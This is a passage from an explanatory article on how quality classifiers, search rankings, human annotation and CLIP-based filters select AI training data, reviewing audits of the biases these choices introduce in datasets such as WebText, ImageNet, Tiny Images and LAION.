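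Changing the ranker in this way has a drawback that the benchmark scores don't measure. Today a developer who dislikes somebody else's quality filter can apply a different one to Common Crawl's archive. If the classifier determines which pages the crawler visits, pages linked from a low-scoring page may never enter the archive, and later developers can't recover them by filtering differently. Ostendorff raises a related concern that the three-page method could reduce the share of languages, regions and types of writing that the classifiers score poorly.

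### Reddit votes as a standard for good text

OpenAI let Reddit's users choose the training pages for GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The WebText dataset contained the web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. That threshold is low, and early votes on a post influence later ones. Most of the selection probably happened before any voting, when somebody decided a page was worth posting.

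OpenAI didn't release WebText, so *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined a public imitation called OpenWebText. It found that 1% of the dataset's 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most, about 1.5% each, followed by the Washington Post and the New York Times. Reddit's users, whose votes selected the pages, were also unrepresentative of the public. In 2016, 71% of them were men, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% called themselves liberal, against 19% conservative.

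For GPT-3, OpenAI then trained a classifier to tell WebText, Wikipedia and books apart from random Common Crawl pages, and favored the Common Crawl pages that looked more like the first group. Reddit votes on links about news and politics therefore helped determine which pages about plumbing and gardening were selected, even when nobody had posted those pages to Reddit.

### How a quality classifier works

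Filters like GPT-3's are now standard. Building one takes three steps.

The developer begins with a *reference set*, a small collection of documents treated as examples of good text. Many teams have used Wikipedia. The reference set for DCLM, a large open dataset, combines answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" with OpenHermes, a collection of machine-written instructions and responses. So both Reddit users and earlier language models helped define good text for DCLM.

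The next step is to train the *scorer*, a small model that learns to distinguish the reference set from ordinary web pages. It has to use little compute per page because it will process billions of them. DCLM's scorer uses only single words and pairs of neighboring words.

Finally, the developer sets a cutoff and keeps the pages that score above it, often less than a tenth of the total. For GPT-3, OpenAI instead sampled pages according to their scores, so some low-scoring pages still got in.

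The score is easy to misread as a measure of similarity to the reference set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show what it measures instead. If the scorer trains on equal numbers of reference texts and web pages and learns the distinction perfectly, the score of a page x is

s(x) = r(x) / (1 + r(x))

where r(x) is how common such a page is in the reference set divided by how common it is on the web. Suppose step-by-step science explanations make up 2% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web, while news reports make up 10% of both. The explanations have a ratio of 20 and score 0.95. The news reports have a ratio of 1 and score 0.5. A strict cutoff keeps the explanations and drops the news, even though the reference set contains five times as much news. The ranking objective is therefore to resemble the reference set and also to differ from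 the ordinary web.

FineWeb-Edu, another widely used dataset, replaces the reference set with an earlier model's ratings. The language model Llama-3-70B rated a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding points as a page met more criteria. Running such a large model on the whole web would cost too much, so the developers trained a smaller one, with 110 million parameters, to predict the ratings. They then used the small model to score all the pages and kept those that scored 3 or more. These scores approximate the ratings of Llama, which was itself trained on text that other rankers had selected.

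### What the filters favor

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description to find out whose writing it tended to select. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. The writers were all students working in the same genre, but they lived in very different places, which census data could describe.

Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, as did larger schools. Each effect was small when the team controlled for the others. The average score was one percentage point higher if home values were twice as high, if the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher, or if the urban share of the population was 14 points higher. Together, the school and neighborhood factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The sample covered only schools that used one company's website template, so it probably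 missed the poorest and richest schools.

Subject matter had a much larger influence. Among opinion articles, pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and sports pieces scored 25 points higher. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower. These differences are consistent with a filter trained on news sites and encyclopedias.

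The filter's scores did not match other measures of quality. The team found no significant difference in scores between about 10,000 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. For essays from an English proficiency exam, the correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' grades was only 0.12, and the essay question predicted the score far better than the grade did. Among Pulitzer-winning books, poetry and plays scored low. These results don't mean that the filter malfunctioned, since OpenAI hadn't built it to detect accuracy or literary merit, but developers can't assume that text rated "high quality" is accurate.

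In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) carried out a much larger audit. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used the owners' descriptions of themselves to identify each site's topic, location and, for individuals, occupation. Then they ran another page from each site through ten filters that AI developers had used. For most filters, they tried both keeping only the top-scoring 10% of pages and removing the bottom 10%. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, it would keep or remove about 10% of the pages from each occupation.

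| Reference set | Kept most often under the strict rule | Removed most often under the mild rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers (43%), game designers (39%) | Home inspectors (31%), residential specialists (27%) |
| Wikipedia | Laureates (35%), sopranos (33%) | Wedding planners (21%), home inspectors (20%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents (32%), mayors (30%) | Quilters (25%), home inspectors (24%) |

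The kept groups clearly match the interests of the people who wrote each reference set. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak. Nearly all the filters preferred pages by individuals to pages by organizations, even within the same topic, although Lucy and colleagues had predicted that they would prefer the polished language of organizations. A country's wealth, another expected source of bias, had no significant relationship with the scores of its pages. For the quality classifiers, many topics affected a page's score more than its owner's continent did, which suggests that these classifiers disadvantage some groups mainly through what those groups write about.

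Location had a larger effect on the tools that check whether a page is in English, another routine step. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. This was partly because Eastern Asian sites included many product catalogs, but pages from Asia still scored lowest on all four language tools after the team controlled for topic. Some of the pages mixed English with another language. On others, the tools misclassified English text because it contained foreign names.

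Style can also change a score while the content stays much the same. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Scores from two similar classifiers that Nvidia released for its Nemotron data rose more. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and about 7% of pages moved from rejection to acceptance at the usual cutoff of 3. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

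Part of the increase could be deserved, because a clear rewrite might be more educational than a messy original. But the researchers offer some evidence that the ratings are too generous. Human annotators who scored 100 documents using Llama's instructions gave scores that averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. However, the annotators were master's students, and the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

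Two classifiers can favor different languages. In Ostendorff's data, DCLM's classifier gave the typical non-English host a score of 0.29 and the typical English host 0.0005. Nemotron's quality classifier scored English hosts higher, at 0.49 compared with 0.37 for non-English ones. Across 462,000 documents, the correlation between the two classifiers' scores was −0.46. One likely reason is that the "ordinary" pages in DCLM's training data came from an English-only collection, so the classifier had no examples of ordinary non-English text. Developers who filter for English first would rarely notice the problem, but anyone who used this classifier to steer a multilingual crawl would get an archive skewed toward non-English pages.

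This also explains part of the earlier result on link rank. The correlation between centrality and DCLM's score is slightly negative over all hosts (−0.08) but slightly positive among English hosts alone (0.06).

### Do the filters make better models?

Developers defend quality classifiers by pointing to how well the resulting models perform. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu matched those trained on 350 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered web text, using a tenth as many tokens. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens each and found gains in other languages too. In Chinese, average accuracy was 40.2% without a filter, 41.9% with a classifier trained on Chinese, and 42.4% with one trained on many languages. In Spanish, the figures were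 36.4%, 37.5% and 38.6%.

Some of this may come from overlap between the classifiers' reference set and the benchmarks. The reference set included questions from two multilingual exams, MMLU and Include, and versions of both were also among the benchmarks. Training on pages that resemble exam questions should help a model answer exam questions. The overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese models also improved on tasks outside the reference set, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

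In the same study, a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French pages much as a French-trained classifier did, with a correlation of 0.88. The language model trained on the Nordic classifier's selections had the best average accuracy in French. The classifier must have learned something that isn't specific to one language. Turki and colleagues say they can't tell whether that is meaning or formatting that good sources share across languages. The Wikipedia rewriting experiment makes formatting a serious possibility.

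Nait Saada and colleagues looked more closely at why filtering works. They trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with different reference sets and cutoffs, then tested them on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Stricter filtering generally raised the scores, which supports the developers' defense. (With a reference set of mathematics pages, the strictest filter made them worse, probably because the text became too specialized.)

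They also measured how well each model predicted the reference texts. With most reference sets, prediction improved at first and then got worse. For two of them, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the texts worse than a model trained on unfiltered web pages. If filtering worked by finding text like the reference set, prediction should have improved as well.

The ratio in the score explains this. A strict cutoff favors text that is rare on the ordinary web, so it matches only the part of the reference set that looks least like web text. When the team divided one reference set into ten groups by score, stricter filtering steadily improved predictions for the top group and sharply worsened them for the bottom one. The top group was also the closest to the science questions. The researchers think the filter helps mostly by removing bad text, with the reference set guiding what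 it removes.

They then tested whether a developer with unlimited reference text should train on it directly. Since no such set existed, they made one by keeping the 20% of web text that scored highest against a smaller reference set. A model trained on this text got 50.1% on ARC-Easy, while a model trained on the 1% of web text that scored highest against the new set got 53.8%. The researchers conclude that filtered data can beat the reference set itself. But their large reference set was only loosely filtered web text, so the comparison may mostly show that a strict filter beats a loose one. It is weaker evidence on whether filtered web pages would beat an equally large library of carefully edited books.

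Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the scores measure quality in general. They argued that training on truly cleaner text should sometimes help a model even with dirty text, because clean examples are easier to learn from. When they dirtied text by shuffling its words, a model trained on a less shuffled collection often did better on a more shuffled one than a model trained on the more shuffled collection itself. But a model trained on pages that a quality classifier scored higher had no consistent advantage on lower-scoring pages. The researchers conclude that developers should treat these filters only as a way to bring training data closer to the tests.

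The benchmark gains still stand, but they are a poor answer to the audits because school science questions don't test what a model knows about home inspection or quilting. A filter could remove most pages on those subjects without lowering the score. Neither audit compared models trained with and without the rejected pages, so the loss on such subjects hasn't been measured. Filtering too strictly can also lower benchmark scores. Gururangan and colleagues cite 2021 work by Leo Gao in which aggressive use of a GPT-3-style filter made a model worse at its tasks.

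## What did image collections built from search results inherit?

A language model can learn from a web page's own text, but an image classifier also needs a label for each picture. Researchers could get labels easily from image search by typing in a noun, downloading the results and using the noun as the label. The search engine's ranking then determined both which pictures entered the dataset and how they were labeled.

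### 80 Million Tiny Images

In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman wanted to know whether a very simple method could recognize objects if it had enough examples. The method finds the stored pictures that look most like a new one and counts their labels as votes on what the new picture shows.

The team took its words from WordNet, a database of English that arranges nouns by meaning, so that "whippet" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". It sent all 75,846 non-abstract nouns to seven search engines: Altavista, Ask, Cydral, Flickr, Google, Picsearch and Webshots. Over eight months, a program downloaded up to 3,000 of the returned images per word. Removing blank images and duplicates under the same word left 79,302,017 images for 75,062 nouns. The team shrank each one to 32 by 32 pixels, a size at which people can still recognize most scenes.

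The researchers estimated how many labels were wrong by checking 3,526 images by hand, drawn at random from each engine's first 250 results. Accuracy dropped after the 100th result and then settled at around 44%. It also depended on the engine and the search word. About 80% of the images for kinds of bird were correct, but only 26% of those for kinds of artist. A later team put the share of clean images in the collection lower, at 10% to 25%. That team may have applied a stricter standard, but it didn't explain the difference.

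Torralba and colleagues accepted these errors because they expected the correct labels to win the vote among many similar pictures. But voting can't correct a skew that all the pictures share, and the researchers noted that objects in internet photographs tend to be centered and fairly large.

The collection also supplied the pictures for CIFAR-10, a small dataset used in several of the repeated retraining experiments described earlier. CIFAR-10's makers produced their own labels, which corrected the wrong names, but they could choose only from pictures that the search engines had returned.

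### Which faults came from the word list?

Researchers used Tiny Images for more than a decade before anyone audited it. *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) then showed that its categories included racist and sexist slurs. Nearly 2,000 images were labeled with the same racial slur, VentureBeat reported, and other categories included "rape suspect" and "child molester". The collection also contained photographs taken up women's skirts without their consent.

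After press coverage of the audit, the creators withdrew the dataset, apologized, and asked other researchers to delete their copies. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they blamed an automated procedure "that relied on nouns from WordNet". They did not try to clean the collection, because it was so large and its pictures so small that even a manual inspection might miss offensive images.

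The offensive categories came from WordNet, which records the words people use, including insults. A program that searches for every noun in it turns each insult into a category. Other datasets built on WordNet had the same problem. Prabhu and Birhane found that Tencent's ML-Images dataset still had at least 315 categories, including "bad person" and "mamma's boy", that the makers of ImageNet, another large collection, had marked for removal from their own. ImageNet's makers had flagged 1,593 of their 2,832 categories of people. Paid workers had checked the pictures in those categories, but checking whether a picture fits its category doesn't remove offensive categories.

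WordNet contains no photographs, so every face that appeared under a slur came from the web and the search engines. Harmless words could bring in harmful pictures too. In the most widely used part of ImageNet, Prabhu and Birhane identified 62 misogynistic images, some of them pornographic or taken without consent, in categories such as "bikini" and "miniskirt". The pictures may well have matched those words, and a better word list would not have kept them out, though Prabhu and Birhane think explicit instructions to the workers could have.

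The wrong labels also came mainly from the search results. Removing every slur from the list would not have made the labels more accurate for most of the pictures labeled as kinds of artist.

### How ImageNet combined search with human checking

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) used the same word list for *ImageNet* but treated search results only as candidates. They estimated that about 10% of image search results were correct, so they needed roughly 10,000 candidates per category to get 500 to 1,000 good pictures.

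Search engines returned at most about a thousand images per query, so the ImageNet team ran more queries. For the whippet, a small greyhound-like dog, it also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". It then translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the candidate images came from Flickr and other search engines.

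Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then saw the candidate images with a definition of the category and marked those that contained the object. Some categories needed more votes than others, so the team first asked at least ten people about a sample of images from each category and used their answers to calculate how far to trust a given set of votes. Two votes in favor and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. The team then collected votes on each remaining image until it was confident enough in the result.

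Human checking removed almost all the wrong labels from ImageNet. An independent group of checkers found 99.7% of the labels correct in a sample of categories, and Russakovsky and colleagues later found five errors in 1,500 test images. By 2014, ImageNet held 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories. A subset of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories became the standard training set for image recognition.

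The workers could reject a picture but couldn't add one, so the collection could contain only images that the search engines had returned. The workers, who could see each image, then narrowed the selection further by voting. Deng and colleagues tried to protect variety by telling workers to accept objects that were partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. But each picture needed a convincing majority, and an unusual view of an object is probably less likely to get one.

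### Rebuilding ImageNet from captions

To find out how much this selection mattered, Shirali and Hardt (2024), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, built a second ImageNet without looking at the images. They used LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million pictures with accompanying text from web pages. (Its makers had already used an earlier model, CLIP, to discard pictures that didn't match their text.)

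Shirali and Hardt first selected pictures whose captions contained one of WordNet's terms for an ImageNet category, which left 21 million. They then compared each caption with the category's name and definition, because a matching word can have the wrong meaning. "Puma", for instance, is one of WordNet's terms for the cougar, but on the web it usually means the sports brand. They also dropped pictures that matched several categories, that LAION had tagged as unsafe, or that had the category's name written in them. The result, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 categories.

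Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet's own test images when every category counted equally. When categories were weighted by how common they are on the web, accuracy fell by another 5 to 10 points.

The new pictures do not seem to be harder in general. CLIP, which can classify pictures without training on ImageNet, scored only 2 points differently on the two sets, though this is somewhat weak evidence because CLIP had helped choose LAION's pictures. The clearer difference was that, in almost two thirds of the categories, LAIONet's pictures resembled one another significantly less than ImageNet's did. The models tended to do worse in the categories where LAIONet was more varied than ImageNet, which suggests they had learned a narrow range of appearances for each object.

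### Why choosing by caption limits the bias

Shirali and Hardt explain the difference with two causal diagrams. In both, a category such as "lemon" gives rise to a picture and a caption. In LAIONet's diagram, only the caption directly affects whether the picture is included, while in ImageNet's, the picture itself does too.

Suppose that 30% of the pictures captioned "lemon" are studio shots and 70% show lemons in kitchens. A program that reads only the captions can't tell them apart, so it admits both kinds at the same rate and the dataset keeps the 30–70 split. Now suppose that a selector who sees the pictures admits 90% of the studio shots and 45% of the kitchen scenes. Studio shots then make up about 46% of the dataset. In the reweighting formula given earlier, the admission probability now varies among pictures with the same caption.

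A caption conveys only a little information about the picture, so it acts as a bottleneck that reduces bias but doesn't remove it. People who write "lemon" under a photograph may take different photographs from people who write nothing, and a caption such as "lemon on a white background" reveals the setting. Shirali and Hardt reduced the second problem by searching only for the name and meaning of each category, not for visual descriptions.

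They tested the explanation in three further ways:

- **Stricter and looser voting.** Another team had previously built new test sets by ImageNet's method, in three versions. On average, 73%, 85% or 93% of workers had agreed that a picture belonged in its category. The version with the least agreement was the most like LAIONet in its variety, and stricter versions were more like ImageNet.
- **The original captions.** Other researchers had recovered the Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for about a third of ImageNet's images. Some of these texts fitted their category poorly and fitted many other categories better, so the text alone probably didn't get those pictures chosen.
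- **Matching captions.** For each recovered text, Shirali and Hardt found the LAION picture with the most similar caption. These pictures were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the categories.

All three results suggest that the pictures were selected partly for their visual content. Shirali and Hardt think human annotators did most of this selection. They find it plausible that the search engines also used visual features, but they can't determine the exact mechanism. Only the voting test directly varies the annotators' role. The two caption tests would give the same result if a search engine had favored typical-looking pictures before any annotator saw them.

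Some of LAIONet's extra variety may come from its source, since many of ImageNet's pictures came from Flickr before 2010, while LAION's came from web pages crawled between 2014 and 2021. LAION's pool was also filtered with CLIP, so it wasn't chosen purely by text. However, a filter that favors clear matches between picture and text would probably make the pictures more alike, so it is unlikely to explain the extra variety.

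### How a classifier can exaggerate a skew

A model trained on a narrow range of lemon pictures loses some accuracy, but one trained on a skewed collection of pictures of people can learn a stereotype. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found this with the imSitu dataset, which labels each image with the activity it shows and who or what is taking part. The team kept 212 activities that people perform, which left about 60,000 images.

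In the training images of cooking, the cook was a woman 67% of the time and a man 33%. A model trained on the dataset then labeled new images, and in those it identified as cooking, it labeled the cook a woman 84% of the time and a man 16%. The often-quoted figures of 33% and 68% are the gaps between women and men in the training data and the predictions, respectively, not the shares of women.

Cooking was an extreme case. The model exaggerated the existing gender skew for just under half of the activities, and the average increase across all activities was 5 percentage points. The average increase was 7.2 points for activities in which one gender already made up at least 70% of the people.

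An ideal generative model reproduces the proportions in its training data, as described earlier, but this model could exaggerate them because it had to give one best answer for each image. If two thirds of the cooks in the training data were women, and a blurry picture doesn't show whether the cook is a man or a woman, the best guess is "woman". The model would therefore give that answer for every such picture, rather than for two thirds of them. It predicted the activity and the person together, which let it rely on such associations when the picture was unclear.

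Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem without collecting new images. They adjusted the model's predictions across the whole test set so that the proportion of men and women for each activity stayed close to that in the training data. This cut the average exaggeration on imSitu by 40.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The adjusted predictions still had the skew of the training data.

The study shows how a model can enlarge a skew in its training images, but it can't show where the skew began. Zhao and colleagues describe the images only as coming from the web, so their results aren't evidence about any search engine's ranking.

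### What Google Images shows for "doctor"

Two large studies measured a search engine's results directly. For the first, *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues took 3,495 words for kinds of people, such as "doctor" and "neighbor", from WordNet. In August 2020, they collected Google's top 100 images for each word, using fresh accounts so that browsing history could not affect the results. Three people judged the gender of each face.

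The team scored each word from −1, if every face was female, to 1, if every face was male. For 685 occupations that it could match with US census data, the average score was 0.15 in Google Images and 0.08 in the census, or roughly 57.5% and 54% men. Google's images therefore overrepresented men in these occupations, but only by about 3.5 percentage points on average.

They also compared the images with text from Google News, using a model that measures how often a word appears in the same contexts as words for men or women. Across 2,986 words, the average score was 0.14 for images and 0.03 for text. This comparison is less direct than the one with the census because the text scores had to be rescaled to match the image scores. The researchers report that other ways of scaling gave the same result.

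An experiment with 423 people tested whether the pictures affect beliefs. Some participants searched Google Images for pictures of occupations, some searched Google News for descriptions of them, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. Afterward, those who had searched for pictures associated the occupations with one gender more strongly than either of the other groups did, by 0.06 on the same scale. For instance, the rating for "model" was −0.32 among people who had read text and −0.62 among those who had seen pictures.

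*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined age in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women appeared younger than men on all five sites. Judges sorted the faces in Google's images into seven age groups, and women were on average 0.37 of a group younger than men.

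This also differs from the census, although the comparison is coarse. The census data don't give age by gender for individual occupations, so the researchers combined 867 occupations into five industries. In sales, for example, women were older than men in every census year examined, but men were older in Google's images. In management, the census also showed an age gap, but the gap in Google's images was larger.

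The same study then tested ChatGPT, using GPT-4o mini in June 2024. The researchers asked it to write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, most of them for applicants with a male or female name. They had matched the names for popularity, ethnicity and the age people associate with them. The women in the résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience.

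ChatGPT then scored its own résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and scores rose more with age for men than for women, though young women scored higher than young men. The older applicants' résumés could also list more experience, so their higher scores don't by themselves show a preference for age.

### The ranking or the web beneath it?

Neither study can show how much of the skew comes from Google's ranking. Suppose that 60% of all the pictures of doctors on the web show men, and that 70% of Google's top 100 do. The ranking would then account for ten percentage points and the web for the rest. The researchers could measure only the top 100. To find the other number, they would need a random sample of the candidate pool (all the pictures Google could have returned), which outsiders can't see.

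Census data can't show why Google's results differ from the workforce. Google may rank pictures of men higher, or photographers, businesses and stock-photo companies may publish more of them. Guilbeault and colleagues suggest that bloggers' choices and the tastes of people who read news and buy stock images explain part of the skew. They also found that the skew persisted after they accounted for each picture's position in the results. That makes it less likely that a few top-ranked pictures were responsible, but it doesn't rule out bias in which pictures reached the top 100.

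Google's ranking can't be the only cause of these biases. The 2024 study also found gender bias in images from Wikipedia and IMDb, which Google doesn't rank. In the 2025 study, the age gap was larger on Wikipedia, at 0.71 of an age group, than in Google's results, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the Wikipedia sample covered only 1,251 of the categories.

A better test would give several rankers the same pool of pictures and compare their choices with a random sample, as Ostendorff did for the order in which a crawler visits websites. The accuracy check for Tiny Images did part of this. It compared several engines on the same list of words and found that some were more accurate than others. But the engines searched different pools, since Flickr covered only its own users' photographs, and the check measured whether labels were correct, not who appeared in the pictures.

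The evidence also doesn't show that models learned to associate men with older age from search results. Neither of Guilbeault's studies involved training a model on Google's images, and the résumé test can't trace ChatGPT's assumptions to any particular part of its training data. Guilbeault and colleagues also examined GPT-2, whose training text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to. It strongly associated male categories with older age, with a correlation of 0.87 across the 3,495 words. So a model trained without any pictures from Google Images had acquired the same association that appears in Google's results.

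## What happens when an earlier model scores the images?

LAIONet's images come from a caption search of LAION-400M, a collection that an earlier model had already filtered. LAION, a nonprofit, gathered images from Common Crawl with their alt-text, the description a web page supplies for readers who can't see the picture. Much alt-text is missing or meaningless. Website owners often write it to rank better in search engines, as Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) note in *Who's in and who's out?*. Nobody could check hundreds of millions of descriptions by hand, so LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to decide which ones matched their pictures.

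### How CLIP judges a caption

CLIP turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers, and turns a text into another list of the same length. OpenAI trained it on about 400 million picture-text pairs so that a picture's embedding would point in nearly the same direction as its own caption's and away from those of other captions. The usual measure of agreement is *cosine similarity*:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

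Here u is the picture's embedding and v is the caption's. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) discarded every pair that scored below 0.3, a cutoff they chose by looking at examples. That left 413 million pairs. For LAION-5B, its larger successor, the cutoff for English captions was 0.28, and filtering reduced about 50 billion pairs to 5.85 billion.

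OpenAI's CLIP model determined which captions counted as matches. An accurate caption could be rejected along with the junk if it was in a language that rarely appeared in CLIP's training data.

OpenAI had also selected CLIP's own training data. It searched for image-text pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Hong and colleagues suspect that CLIP gives higher scores to pairs resembling its training data, but they can't confirm this because OpenAI never released that data.

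### Whose images pass the filter?

Hong and colleagues used CLIP to score 12.8 million image-text pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for comparing data filters, and kept the top-scoring 30%, as DataComp's makers had done. English captions made up 35.5% of a sample of the raw data, and 48% of them passed the filter, which would raise their share of the filtered data to about 57%. Languages that were rarer in the raw data tended to have lower pass rates, so the filter reduced their share further.

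The team also used face-recognition software to guess the gender of people in about 11,000 pictures that showed a single face. Before filtering, there were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women, so men made up about 59% of the faces. Afterward, there were 63.9% more, and men made up about 62%. Captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" failed the filter much more often than captions with other identity words.

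The filter disadvantaged some minorities but not others. When the team grouped faces by their similarity to a reference set of photographs, those grouped as Black passed most often and those grouped as Asian least often, with White faces in between. Pictures of women's faces passed less often than men's, but 61% of captions containing "woman" or "women" passed, about twice the overall rate. Captions that name what is visible probably score well, but many pictures of women have captions that don't mention the person.

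These differences in pass rates don't prove that CLIP rejects a picture because of who is in it. Some groups' pictures may come from websites with better alt-text. Stock-photo sites, which use descriptions to help sell their pictures, had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website.

DataComp had good reason to use CLIP, because the best filter it tested included it. It judged filters mainly by how well the resulting models classified and retrieved images, and such tests can miss a loss of cultural diversity. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering with CLIP reduced cultural diversity even when starting from 100 billion pairs. However, the filtered set contained only English captions, so CLIP's scores may not explain the whole loss.

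The same study suggests why developers might not notice. Without a quality filter, increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs hardly changed results on standard Western-centered tests. But accuracy at guessing where household photographs came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7% with the same amount of computing. The extra data contained rare material that the standard tests barely measure.

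### From photo contests to Stable Diffusion

A dull picture with an accurate caption can pass CLIP's test, so LAION built a second model, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, to find attractive ones. It estimates how much people would like a picture, on a scale from 1 to 10. LAION trained it on three sets of ratings, which Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*.

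| Dataset | Pictures | Source of the pictures | Raters | Median ratings per picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 | Contests on dpchallenge.com, 2002–2012 | Members of this English-language photography site | 201 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | 146,372 | Image generators | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | LAION-5B | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

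The 50 most active SAC volunteers supplied 87.4% of the dataset's ratings. According to its documentation, the raters were mostly Western and their taste would lean toward "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". Schuhmann treated the three datasets equally in training, so one volunteer's score for a generated picture could count as much as the average of 200 photographers' votes.

The ratings didn't all measure the same thing. Voters on dpchallenge.com judged how well a photograph suited a contest's theme, and photographs in contests about unpleasant themes such as fear got lower scores. AVA includes the full spread of votes because disagreement often marked an unconventional picture, but training on the average discarded that information.

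The predictor multiplies each number in a picture's CLIP embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it can respond only to features that the embedding records. LAION also tried more complex models, some of which predicted the ratings slightly better. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) reports that LAION chose the simpler model because its ranking of LAION-5B looked best "in our subjective view". The final ranking therefore reflected the developers' taste as well as the raters'.

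LAION used the predictor to score the 2.37 billion images in LAION-5B with English captions. About 1.2 billion scored at least 4.5, 600 million at least 5, and 625,000 at least 6.5. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, trained it on the images that scored 5 or more, about a quarter of the total.

Stable Diffusion's developers didn't use aesthetic scores from the start. According to the model card on Hugging Face, they trained version 1-1 for 431,000 steps on pictures they had not selected by score. Version 1-2 continued from version 1-1 with 515,000 steps on pictures that scored above 5, were large enough and probably had no watermark. Later versions also continued on high-scoring pictures. The released models had therefore seen lower-scoring pictures, but more than half of their training steps came after the selection.

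Some of SAC's pictures came from an early version of Stable Diffusion, as Biderman's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* confirms. People's ratings of those pictures helped train the predictor that chose training pictures for the public versions of Stable Diffusion.

### How researchers recovered this history

Taylor and colleagues combined their audit with a *trace ethnography*, which reconstructs what people did from the documents they left behind. They read LAION's announcement, the code and data repositories, and the paper that introduced AVA. The announcement linked to AVA and SAC but not to LAION-Logos, and a web search for LAION-Logos found only passing references.

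The team then searched LAION's public Discord server and found a link to an unlisted, roughly ten-minute video in which Schuhmann explained how he had made the predictor. The video led them to the logo ratings, which had one sentence of documentation. In the video, Schuhmann also said he could no longer find some of the code he had used to prepare the data, and asked for volunteers to reproduce the work.

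Schuhmann reported 15,000 logos in his announcement, but Taylor and colleagues counted 26,730 images. The public records don't include his reasons for choosing these three datasets. In Thoukydidis and hlky's *Collaboration between LAION and the Stable Horde*, LAION later acknowledged that the ratings were limited and announced a plan to collect more with a volunteer network. According to Taylor and colleagues, LAION had not released a new aesthetic model by January 2026.

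### What gets a high score?

For the audit, Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of pictures that scored at least 6.5 with those of all 1.2 billion that scored at least 4.5. They used *pointwise mutual information*, the logarithm of the ratio of how often a word appears in the high-scoring group to how often it would appear there by chance. It is zero when the two frequencies are equal.

Of the identity words they checked, "woman" and "women" had the highest value. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people appeared less often than expected by chance. The high-scoring group had 15,706 captions mentioning women, 102 mentioning "gay", 20 mentioning "lesbian" and none mentioning "nonbinary". Hong and colleagues' face results show the opposite pattern for women, which suggests that the two filters may partly offset each other, but nobody has measured their combined effect on the same pictures.

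The team also scored paintings from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia. Only 1 of 762 pictures by Pablo Picasso and none of 479 by Salvador Dalí scored 6.5 or higher, compared with 208 of 214 by Edouard Cortès, a French painter known for Paris street scenes. None of the nearly 5,000 abstract paintings reached that score.

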